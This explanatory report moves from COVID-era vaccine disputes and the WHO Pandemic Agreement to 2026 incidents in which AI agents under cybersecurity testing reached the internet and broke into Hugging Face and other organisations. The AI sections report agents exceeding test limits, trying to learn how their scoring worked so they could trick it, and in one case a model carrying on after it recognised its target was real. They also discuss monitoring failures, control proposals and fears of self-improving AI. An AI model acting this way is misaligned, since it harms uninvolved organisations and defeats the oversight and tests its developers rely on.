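The EU's main dispute over vaccine supplies was with a company, the British-Swedish firm AstraZeneca. In August 2020, the European Commission ordered 300 million doses from it, with an option for 100 million more. Under the contract's estimated schedule, the EU would receive all 300 million by the end of June 2021. But the contract required the company only to make its "best reasonable efforts", meaning the efforts a similar company would make given the urgent need for a vaccine.

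In January 2021, a week before the EU approved its vaccine, AstraZeneca announced that it would deliver far fewer doses than planned. It delivered about 30 million doses by the end of March, instead of about 120 million. The company blamed low yields at a plant in Belgium. Its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said that Britain had signed up three months before the EU, which left more time to solve such problems, and that the company had promised the EU only its best efforts. The Commission replied that the contract also covered plants in Britain, whose output was going to British patients.

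Soriot's explanation was incomplete because Britain's formal contract was dated one day after the EU's, although Britain had helped finance production since the spring. The Commission said little about its own slowness in placing orders. Britain was then vaccinating people several times as fast, and European voters had noticed.

At the end of January, the Commission required companies to obtain permission before exporting vaccines. It also announced controls on vaccines entering Northern Ireland from the EU, but withdrew them within hours after the British and Irish governments protested. In March, Italy used the new rules to block the export of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia. Yet the EU allowed most exports, and by mid-March it had sent about 41 million doses to 33 countries. Britain and the United States exported very few. The EU drew more criticism, perhaps because it had announced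 its controls, while Britain and the United States had used contracts to keep doses at home.

The Commission sued AstraZeneca in a Brussels court in April, demanding 120 million doses by the end of June. On 18 June, the judge ordered the company to deliver 50 million more by late September or pay €10 for each missing dose. He found that AstraZeneca had seriously breached its contract by not using a British plant to supply the EU. But he ordered far less than the Commission had demanded, and AstraZeneca said the court had found that the EU had no right to priority over the company's other customers. Both sides claimed victory, and they settled in September. AstraZeneca promised to deliver the remaining 200 million doses by March 2022, nine months later than planned, with price reductions if it was late again.

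By then the EU relied mainly on Pfizer and had little need for the missing doses. Both sides could easily blame each other partly because the contract required effort, and only the company knew how much effort it had made. Compliance would have been easier to check if the contract had set a fixed quantity with a penalty for each missing dose, as the judge later did, but no company would have accepted those terms at a low price before it knew whether its vaccine worked.

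### Would suspending patents have helped?

In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) suspend patents and related rights on COVID-19 products during the pandemic. More than 100 countries eventually supported them, according to *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX*. The EU, Britain, Switzerland and most large drug companies opposed the proposal.

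Supporters argued that a few companies should not decide how much vaccine the world could have, especially after governments had paid for much of the research. WTO rules already let a government license a patented medicine without its owner's consent, but it must do so one product at a time, and exporting the medicine takes further steps. Bolivia tried to use these rules in 2021 to buy vaccines from a small Canadian manufacturer but never received a dose.

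Opponents replied that patents were not what limited production. A new manufacturer needs trained staff, scarce ingredients and detailed knowledge of the process, and a patent waiver provides none of these. They also feared that companies would invest less in the next pandemic if they expected to lose their rights.

Moderna's vaccine offers some evidence for both sides. In October 2020, the company promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, yet no competitor brought a copy to market in 2021, which suggests that patents were not the main obstacle. But scientists in South Africa made a small laboratory batch by early 2022 without Moderna's help, so copying the vaccine was possible and would presumably have been faster with it. AstraZeneca transferred its methods to the Serum Institute, which made more than a billion doses. Sharing know-how would probably have achieved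 more than suspending patents, but it is harder to compel.

COVAX took no position on intellectual property, saying it was outside its work. A campaigner at Amnesty International thought this was self-defeating. Staying neutral was probably also prudent, because COVAX needed doses from the companies that owned the patents.

The United States endorsed a waiver for vaccines in May 2021, and WTO members agreed on a narrower one in June 2022. It allowed developing countries, for five years, to authorise the production and export of patented COVID-19 vaccines without the patent owner's consent. It did not cover treatments or tests, or require anyone to share know-how. When it was agreed, the world already had more vaccine than it was using, and apparently no country has used the waiver.

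### What the Pandemic Agreement requires

Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty to improve the response to future pandemics. On 19 May 2025, they approved the WHO Pandemic Agreement in committee by 124 votes to none. Italy, Poland, Russia, Iran and Israel were among the 11 countries that abstained, according to IISD's *WHO member states adopt pandemic agreement*. Governments adopted the agreement by consensus on 20 May. The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part.

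The parties to the Pandemic Agreement must draw up plans to detect outbreaks, reduce the spread of disease from animals to people, and keep laboratories safe. These duties are subject to national law and available resources, among many other qualifications (WHO, 2025).

The articles on sharing medical products are weaker still (full text in "The World and Japan" Database, 2025). During a pandemic, each government "shall consider" setting aside part of its purchases for countries in difficulty. It "should avoid" stockpiles that unnecessarily exceed its expected needs. The parties also "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted and temporary. Neither Canada's orders nor India's export halt would clearly have broken any of these rules.

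Technology transfer was the last point in dispute. According to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), negotiators worked for more than 24 hours without a break on the final day, with some countries insisting on a strictly voluntary approach and others wanting stronger obligations. The agreement refers to transfer "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken".

The strongest provision is an exchange called Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, each participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract to give WHO rapid access, during a pandemic, to a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it made them. The manufacturer would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices.

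Had this arrangement applied in 2021, WHO could have received about 1.9 billion doses, which is 20 per cent of the 9.72 billion given by that December and almost exactly COVAX's target. The minimum donation of 10 per cent would have been 972 million, about what COVAX delivered. WHO would have received the doses steadily from the start, whereas many of COVAX's arrived at the end of the year. The comparison assumes that every manufacturer takes part, including those in China, and that no government stops the doses at its border, although the agreement does not prohibit this.

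### The unfinished annex

The exchange does not exist yet. Governments left its details to an annex, and no country can sign the agreement until WHO's members adopt the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement for it to take effect, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026, and gave themselves another year.

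The main dispute is over what manufacturers must promise and when. Developing countries want standard contracts that oblige companies to share their products in return for samples and data. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly every regional group that spoke when talks resumed in September 2026 made this demand. African countries want companies to sign before they receive any data. The EU opposes such contracts, and its chief negotiator has criticised what he calls a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for an alliance of developing countries, replied that it is normal to want to know what each side has promised.

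The timing matters because a government can bargain by withholding samples but cannot take back a genetic sequence once it is public. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Its protest led to a 2011 arrangement under which flu vaccine makers promise WHO part of their output in a pandemic.

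Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries also want researchers to be able to download sequences anonymously. Anonymous downloads would make it very hard to prove that a company had used a sequence. The best argument for open access is that, in January 2020, vaccine design began within hours because nobody had to sign anything first. A possible compromise is to let anyone who registers download the data, and to charge only companies that later sell a product based on it.

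Whatever the negotiators decide, the exchange will do little to reward an individual country for reporting an outbreak. WHO is to distribute its share according to health risk and need, so a country gets no more for reporting promptly than for hiding its cases. Allocating by risk and need is a sensible way to save lives, but a country that reports may still face travel bans, as South Africa did after it announced Omicron. The annex can make sharing fairer between rich and poor countries even if that penalty remains.

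Progress has been slow. In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by the campaign group Third World Network. After two more weeks of talks in November, governments reported significant progress, including on how companies would share benefits under a legally binding system. They planned three more rounds before a new deadline in May 2027 (*Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, Boursorama, 2026).

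### Was there more solidarity than the blame suggests?

Posocco and Watson use Beck's "cooperate or fail" to argue that the pandemic showed what the world can do when highly motivated. They think charities, scientists and ordinary people helped others across borders, while states mostly helped their own citizens. For example, a WHO fund raised $71 million from 170,000 individuals and organisations in ten days.

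Some of Posocco and Watson's evidence is not relevant to Beck's claim. The 750,000 people who volunteered to help Britain's health service were helping their compatriots. Private generosity was also small compared with the more than $10 billion that COVAX raised, mostly from governments. States therefore did more abroad than Posocco and Watson acknowledge, though much less than was needed.

Posocco and Watson's best example of cooperation is the fund that EU leaders agreed to in July 2020, though they treat it cautiously and regard it partly as a vehicle for market reforms. The leaders agreed to borrow €750 billion together and give more than half of it to member states as grants, with the hardest-hit countries among the main beneficiaries. Germany had resisted common debt for years and expected to pay in more than it received. The fund was still costly cooperation, and governments agreed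 on it within months of blocking masks meant for Italy. Those governments already shared a market and a parliament, and most shared a currency. Countries without such ties did nothing similar for one another.

Dennaoui (2020) argues in *Die globale Infektion als Nebenfolge* that governments and WHO looked for others to blame and played down their own part. He also distinguishes the origin of the virus, which may have a local cause, from its rapid spread, which depended on travel, crowded cities and trade that many countries had built up. If he is right, even proof of where the virus came from would not settle who was responsible for the pandemic. Dennaoui shares Beck's hope that catastrophes produce new norms, and the Pandemic Agreement partly fulfils that hope. Its preamble acknowledges that inequities delayed access to medical products, but its articles are mostly requests that governments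 consider doing better.

A simpler explanation is that states cooperated only when they had to give up little. This fits the drug trials, which required little from each country, and the vaccines, which governments shared mainly after offering them to their own people. The EU's recovery fund is the clearest exception.

Low cost can't be the whole explanation, however, because vaccinating poorer countries was also cheap compared with the damage it could prevent. A study for the International Chamber of Commerce estimated in January 2021 that leaving them unvaccinated could cost the world economy up to $9.2 trillion that year, about half of it in rich countries. WHO and its partners were then about $27 billion short of what they needed for vaccines, tests and treatments. The upper estimate assumes that poor countries get no vaccine in 2021, but preventing even a small fraction of that loss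 would have justified paying the full $27 billion. Under Beck and Levy's realism, rich governments should have paid. Free riding better explains why they did not, since each would benefit from a global recovery whoever paid for it, while its own voters wanted the first doses.

By the time vaccines were available, almost every government recognised the danger of COVID-19, so a failure to recognise it can't explain how they shared the vaccines. But because doses were scarce, each government also feared being the last to receive them, and that fear divided them. The blame was less hostile than in the dispute over the virus's origin. COVAX blamed rich countries and manufacturers, and the EU and AstraZeneca took their dispute to court, which produced a delivery schedule.

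States competed for vaccines before they cooperated to share them, and they spent more on competing. Britain and the United States had reserved AstraZeneca doses by May 2020, before COVAX began raising funds. COVAX had no power to lift an export ban or move poorer countries up the queue, and governments have not given WHO either power since.

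## The 2026 AI testing breaches: how companies assigned responsibility

AI developers tested how well their AI agents could hack. An agent is an AI model that carries out a long task on a computer without a person directing each step. Some of the agents got onto the public internet and broke into the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part. In 2026, the developers had to decide how much to say about these accidents, several of which nobody else had noticed.

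The developers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which compete to build the most capable models. A bad accident at one company could bring regulation on all of them, much as Three Mile Island damaged every American utility. But any of them could also gain if customers decided a competitor was more careless.

### Five days without a culprit

The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on 16 July. The company, which runs an online platform where developers share AI models and data, had caught an AI agent inside its systems earlier that week and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not speculate about whose model was used in the attack, which it did not know. The American and Chinese governments, by contrast, made claims about the origin of COVID-19 before it was known.

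OpenAI did not know at first who was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face either. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff found evidence on 20 July that the company's own models were responsible, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI announced this the next day.

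In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) presented the matter as a partnership with Hugging Face to address a security incident. OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving a test, gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions, and quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanking OpenAI for its collaboration. Delangue said separately that he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

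Many security experts disliked the post's tone. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins calls it a public relations announcement first and an admission second. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to the idea that the models had "gone rogue" because people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Other experts quoted in that article were more struck by how much the models had done without human direction.

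Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that developers are responsible for their models even when they do not fully control them. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The model may have carried out the attack, but that doesn't explain why nobody at OpenAI stopped it.

Hugging Face showed OpenAI goodwill, but on 25 July Delangue also asked it for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). Hugging Face needed OpenAI's records to find out what had happened, so its goodwill fits Beck's view that need makes people forgiving. Hugging Face also had a more ordinary reason to stay polite, since OpenAI was its customer.

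OpenAI's competitors also wanted information. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the rival company Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for far more detail so that others could learn from the incident. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declined to answer reporters' questions because the investigation was still under way.

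### How OpenAI's explanation changed

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published 91 pages on the same events.

OpenAI now blamed itself much more than it had in July. It attributed the incident to a systemic failure of security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. The company also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted staff to suspicious activity, but they decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face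 breach* (2026).

The July announcement mentioned none of these warnings. That looks like one of the signs of blame-shifting, but OpenAI may not yet have connected the warnings to the breach. It says that the leaders who responded to an earlier security problem on 5 July were unaware of what the other team had seen. If so, that raises doubts about the company's monitoring.

In July, OpenAI said the models attacked because they were looking for the answers to their test. The outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. The reviewers were able to correct OpenAI's account after only five weeks, largely because the company gave them about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and reasoned. By comparison, the international nuclear advisers took six years to revise the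 Soviet account of Chernobyl.

But OpenAI asked the reviewers to cover only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings its staff had missed in May and June. The review could therefore show in detail what the agents did, but the public had only OpenAI's own account of how its managers had behaved before the attack. Forlini also notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

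### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's admission. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, starting in April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company identified the incidents on 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-in.

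The models had internet access because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor whose test environment it was using. Anthropic promised to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. The same post ends with a list of differences between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's, all of which favour Anthropic, including the claim that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

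That is fair for much of what happened, because Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access and that everything was a simulation. It is less convincing for the four runs in which the oldest model recognised its target was real and carried on. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting those runs, since outsiders could not have learned about them otherwise.

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had done something similar in its tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August and attributed it to a misconfigured testing environment. In the same post, OpenAI reported a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had caught models from OpenAI and another developer acting outside the limits of AISI's tests.

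Meta's case became public on 5 August, when Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported it from unnamed sources and Meta confirmed it. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), whereas Anthropic had described a misunderstanding between two companies. NPR (2026) reported that Meta would not give more details of what its model had done.

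After press reports, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test run by Irregular. Willison (2026) noted the confirmation around the end of September, months after the other developers had disclosed similar cases.

The table compares the cases in which the company or institute involved named a cause.

| Case | Time before disclosure | Who made it public | Cause named |
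|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 5 days from the break-in until the victim disclosed it; 10 until OpenAI did | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | First the models' fixation on a test, later OpenAI's own failures |
| Anthropic's three incidents | About three months from the earliest; 6 days from discovery | Anthropic | A misunderstanding with its contractor |
| OpenAI and Irregular | 6 days after Irregular told OpenAI | OpenAI | A misconfigured test environment |
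| Meta and Irregular | Date of the break-in not disclosed | The press, then Meta | A misconfiguration by the contractor |
| UK AISI's tests | About a week from detection | AISI | Possibly its own failure to set clear limits on internet use |

A long delay in telling victims about a breach can mean that a company was slow to notice it or slow to disclose it. Anthropic was slow to notice, but it told the victims within days of noticing.

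OpenAI's most awkward delay involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent gained access on 18 June, and the company told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. On 28 July, 44 days before telling the government, OpenAI had announced that its review was finding other accounts its models had entered and that it would notify the owners of the services directly. OpenAI therefore knew in July that it had more victims to look for, although it may not yet have found the Medicare breach.

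### The contractor's account

Irregular is a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States. Three developers had named it within two weeks, and it published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, later in August. It wrote that its engineers had invented a company name for one test without realising that a real website used it. The internet connection was open, so a few models attacked the real site. Irregular attributed the choice of name to "human oversight".

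Irregular's defence is partly persuasive. Tests without internet access are less realistic, since real attackers have it. Customers typically get results within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time for checking. The website's security was also so weak that most advanced models could have broken in, so Irregular saw no reason to single out any one model. The company disabled the test and reported that the affected parties had been notified.

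Irregular also stressed that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. That is a weak excuse for a company that runs thousands of simulations before each model's release, because at a rate of one in 10,000, a developer that ordered 30,000 simulations should expect about three break-ins.

Irregular's account drew more criticism than any of the developers' statements. The company claimed that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" because they shared an underlying cause. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause does not make several incidents one. Irregular never gave a total number of incidents, and it examined only one of the three Anthropic had described. It also wrote that it had waited for all relevant customers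 to comment publicly. Google's case came out later, so either Irregular did not yet know about it or its list of relevant customers was incomplete.

Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo was more direct than the company's post in an interview for Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, as the title suggests. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that Irregular also cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a better way to contain them.

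OpenAI and Anthropic said they were still working with Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). Very few organisations can run such tests, so the developers could not easily replace it. Irregular depends on a handful of customers and had little to gain from accusing them. This may be why most of the blame between them was mild, with Meta as the partial exception.

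### Could anyone be held to account?

Beck's idea of organised irresponsibility fits the attack on the website quite well, because the developers, the contractor and the website's owner could each truthfully point to something another had done. The developers had lowered their models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. The contractor had left the connection open and missed the matching name. The developers and the contractor could both have read the records sooner, and the website's owner had neglected its security.

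The law may not settle who is responsible either. Hutchins notes that hacking is generally a crime only if someone does it knowingly. OpenAI did not know that its models were attacking Hugging Face, and nobody can prosecute a model. The victims might still sue for negligence, but they would first have to learn that they had been attacked. Neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly by then whether they had notified regulators.

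The case does not fit Beck's account in one respect, because investigators can trace what happened. Computers record nearly everything an agent does, whereas investigators of the Wuhan outbreak had no comparable records. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions in hours. Anthropic could find six runs among 141,006 and describe the model's reasoning in each.

But companies own those records and choose what to release. Woodward criticised Irregular's report, saying that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". AISI showed that fuller disclosure was possible by naming the models, counting 19 events, giving their detection times and committing to an independent review. As a public body with no product to sell and no harm to report, it risked less by being candid than a company would. Still, if the main obstacle is access to records, governments can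 do more about it than they could about a danger whose causes were unknowable.

### What changed in practice

The companies shared more than they had to. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's technical report. Its models had found and exploited weaknesses in a program, and OpenAI reported those weaknesses to the program's maker. Anthropic planned an outside review by METR with access to all the transcripts. OpenAI also promised to bring together rival developers, national AI institutes and independent testers to agree on safer practices, and Irregular promised a white paper.

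Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance within a week of OpenAI's admission. More than 40 organisations pledged to develop and share open security tools. They complained that safeguards on Anthropic's models had blocked much of Hugging Face's initial analysis of the attack, forcing it to switch to a Chinese model that it could run itself. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort for open models, which anyone can download and modify. The alliance's members probably did want better defences, but many also stood to gain commercially if governments did not restrict open models.

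The companies gave up more by pausing work. OpenAI withdrew the main model involved from research use, delayed its largest training runs, and accepted that stricter controls would slow its research. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and later halted some training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Each company decided to pause independently, without requiring the other to do the same. The call for a joint slowdown came later.

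Politicians and officials responded mainly with questions and demands. Two members of Congress introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations with testing partners unacceptable and asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. A Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face breach followed in September.

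By the end of that month, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, was investigating several leading developers. Its inquiry had reportedly begun before OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face breach. Australia opened its own inquiry after the Medicare case.

### Whether honesty was punished

OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after finding the evidence, and it received a subpoena and weeks of hostile coverage. Google's case stayed out of the news all summer. Developers could conclude that admitting a breach brings an investigation, which would give them a reason to keep quiet, much as a country that expects travel bans has a reason not to report a new virus.

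OpenAI's treatment is weak evidence for this, though, because its breach was also the most serious one known at the time. OpenAI also had little chance of staying silent. Hugging Face was already investigating with outside specialists and had gone to law enforcement, so someone would probably have traced the attack.

The order of events supports the argument that pressure produced the disclosures. Anthropic's first incident happened in April and Google's in May, but none of these cases became public until Hugging Face reported an attack in July. OpenAI's admission then prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular alerted OpenAI two days later. Journalists revealed the Meta and Google cases. Anthropic was the only developer to disclose break-ins that the victims had not noticed and no outsider had asked about, but it started looking because a competitor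 had been caught.

The objection about punishment is stronger when applied to the search for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by voluntarily reviewing old records. A developer that expected a penalty for every incident it found could protect itself by searching less. Penalties for failing to search, or for staying silent after a discovery, would not create that incentive.

### Four competitors and a common danger

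The developers described the danger in similar terms. Anthropic urged other laboratories to check their own tests, and OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The companies' decisions to stop profitable work suggest that they took the danger seriously, although some of the public thought the attack was a marketing stunt.

The companies mostly avoided blaming one another. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report, then explained at some length why its own case was different. The companies were more willing to name a contractor or a model. OpenAI's explanation focused more on its own failings as its investigation went on, the opposite of what research on blame avoidance would predict. Meta's explanation fits that research better.

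The companies mostly acted alone when they took steps that required a sacrifice. Opening agent records to outside researchers meant giving up some secrecy, and the pauses delayed work in a market where time is valuable. No developer accepted a binding duty to report breaches or to let outsiders decide what to examine. American utilities founded their inspection institute nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, so in the autumn of 2026 it was too early to conclude that AI developers would do nothing similar.

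Some parties sought an advantage, but they did little that clearly harmed others. NPR pointed out that Meta announced a preview of a new coding tool on the day it confirmed its breach, and supporters of open models used the attack to argue against restrictions on their products. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up some of their lead during the pauses, without any assurance that Google or Meta would wait.

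## AI developers' calls for a joint slowdown

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause work on more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, and did not ask its competitors to do the same. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would instead pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Later that year, the heads of several rival developers said the whole industry should slow down. Their main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable models, which then do the same, until people can no longer understand or control the results. But a company that shares this fear may still refuse to slow down, because its choice also depends on what it expects its rivals to do.

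### When a pause is worth it

In an invented game, two AI developers each decide whether to pause development. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one continues, it gets 4 by taking business from its rival, which gets 1. If both continue, each gets 2. Continuing also risks a disaster that lowers each developer's payoff by 10. The chance of disaster is *p* if one developer continues and *q* if both do.

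If a company's rival pauses, the company gets 3 by pausing too and an average of 4 − 10*p* by continuing, so it should pause only if *p* is more than 0.1. If the rival continues, the company gets an average of 1 − 10*p* by pausing and 2 − 10*q* by continuing, so it should pause only if *q* − *p* is more than 0.1.

| *p* | *q* | If the rival pauses: pause / continue | If the rival continues: pause / continue | Stable result |
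|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 3 / 3.5 | 0.5 / 1 | Both continue |
| 5% | 20% | 3 / 3.5 | 0.5 / 0 | One pauses, the other continues |
| 20% | 25% | 3 / 2 | −1 / −0.5 | Both pause, or both continue |
| 20% | 40% | 3 / 2 | −1 / −2 | Both pause |

A shared danger can therefore lead to joint restraint or to a race, even if both companies agree on how large it is. When the risks are 20 and 25 per cent, each company wants to do whatever the other does. Two companies that are racing would each gain 3.5 by pausing together, but neither would gain by pausing first.

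A greater danger does not necessarily make companies more willing to pause. If the risk were 50 per cent with one company continuing and 55 per cent with both, a company whose rival continued would expect −4 from pausing and −3.5 from continuing. Pausing would reduce the risk only slightly, because the rival could cause the disaster alone.

Promises to pause help only in some versions of the game. If the risks are 5 and 10 per cent, each company gains by breaking its promise. If they are 20 and 25 per cent, a company that pauses gains 1 if its rival also pauses and loses 0.5 if its rival continues, so it should pause if it thinks the chance that the rival will pause is better than one in three. A believable promise from the rival could be enough to persuade it. But if the rival puts the risks at 5 and 10 per cent, the rival will continue regardless, and the more worried company will then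 continue too.

Real developers can slow down partially and respond to one another over time, which makes cooperation easier than in a single choice, although having more than two developers makes it harder. The game still suggests why Anthropic tied its promise to its lead. A company that is far ahead loses less business during a pause, so its payoff from pausing alone is higher than 1.

### From a conditional offer to 1,171 signatures

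In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that leading developers might collectively agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*. In June 2026, Anthropic asked AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

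The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses Anthropic's June offer to pause if others do, arguing that the company would never have to honour it because at least one rival would always refuse. That may prove right, but a sincere company in the 20 and 25 per cent game would make the same offer, so the offer alone can't show whether Anthropic is sincere.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

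The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and did not commit their employers to anything. John Schulman of Thinking Machines thought the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge has some value if each company would pause when it expected the others to. Executives could now see that senior people at rival companies shared their worry, but they could not learn from the statement whether those companies would stop.

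### Nine hours in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it.

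Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan began with independent evaluators who would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and he wanted governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states.

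*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, endorsed the essay within an hour, and that Altman followed at 12.30 p.m. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

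ETV Bharat reported three days later that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. He is right that companies need no agreement if each has enough reason of its own to hold back dangerous models, as in the 20 and 40 per cent game. Amodei's plan assumes that companies do not have enough reason to do this on their own.

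President Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The companies needed his government's help for much of what Amodei had proposed.

### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee compliance. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no law enforces it.

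Officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA (2026), which relied on a White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It must also announce how it will monitor its models' alignment and stop them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

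These deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. But none limits how fast companies may develop more capable models, which probably explains why Trump could sign the accord after rejecting a slowdown. The companies also gave up little by signing. Several had already promised to let in outside evaluators, and after the summer's breaches they all had their own reasons to control their agents better.

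### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned from voluntary promises to legislation. He wanted developers at or near the frontier to assess risks before they start training a model, use it internally, or release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. A regulator could block training or deployment if safety had not kept pace with a model's capabilities.

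Amodei also proposed a waiting period for recursive self-improvement. A developer that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait would give people time to study one model before it helps to build another. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic began its own trial with a 14-day wait, which would allow 26.

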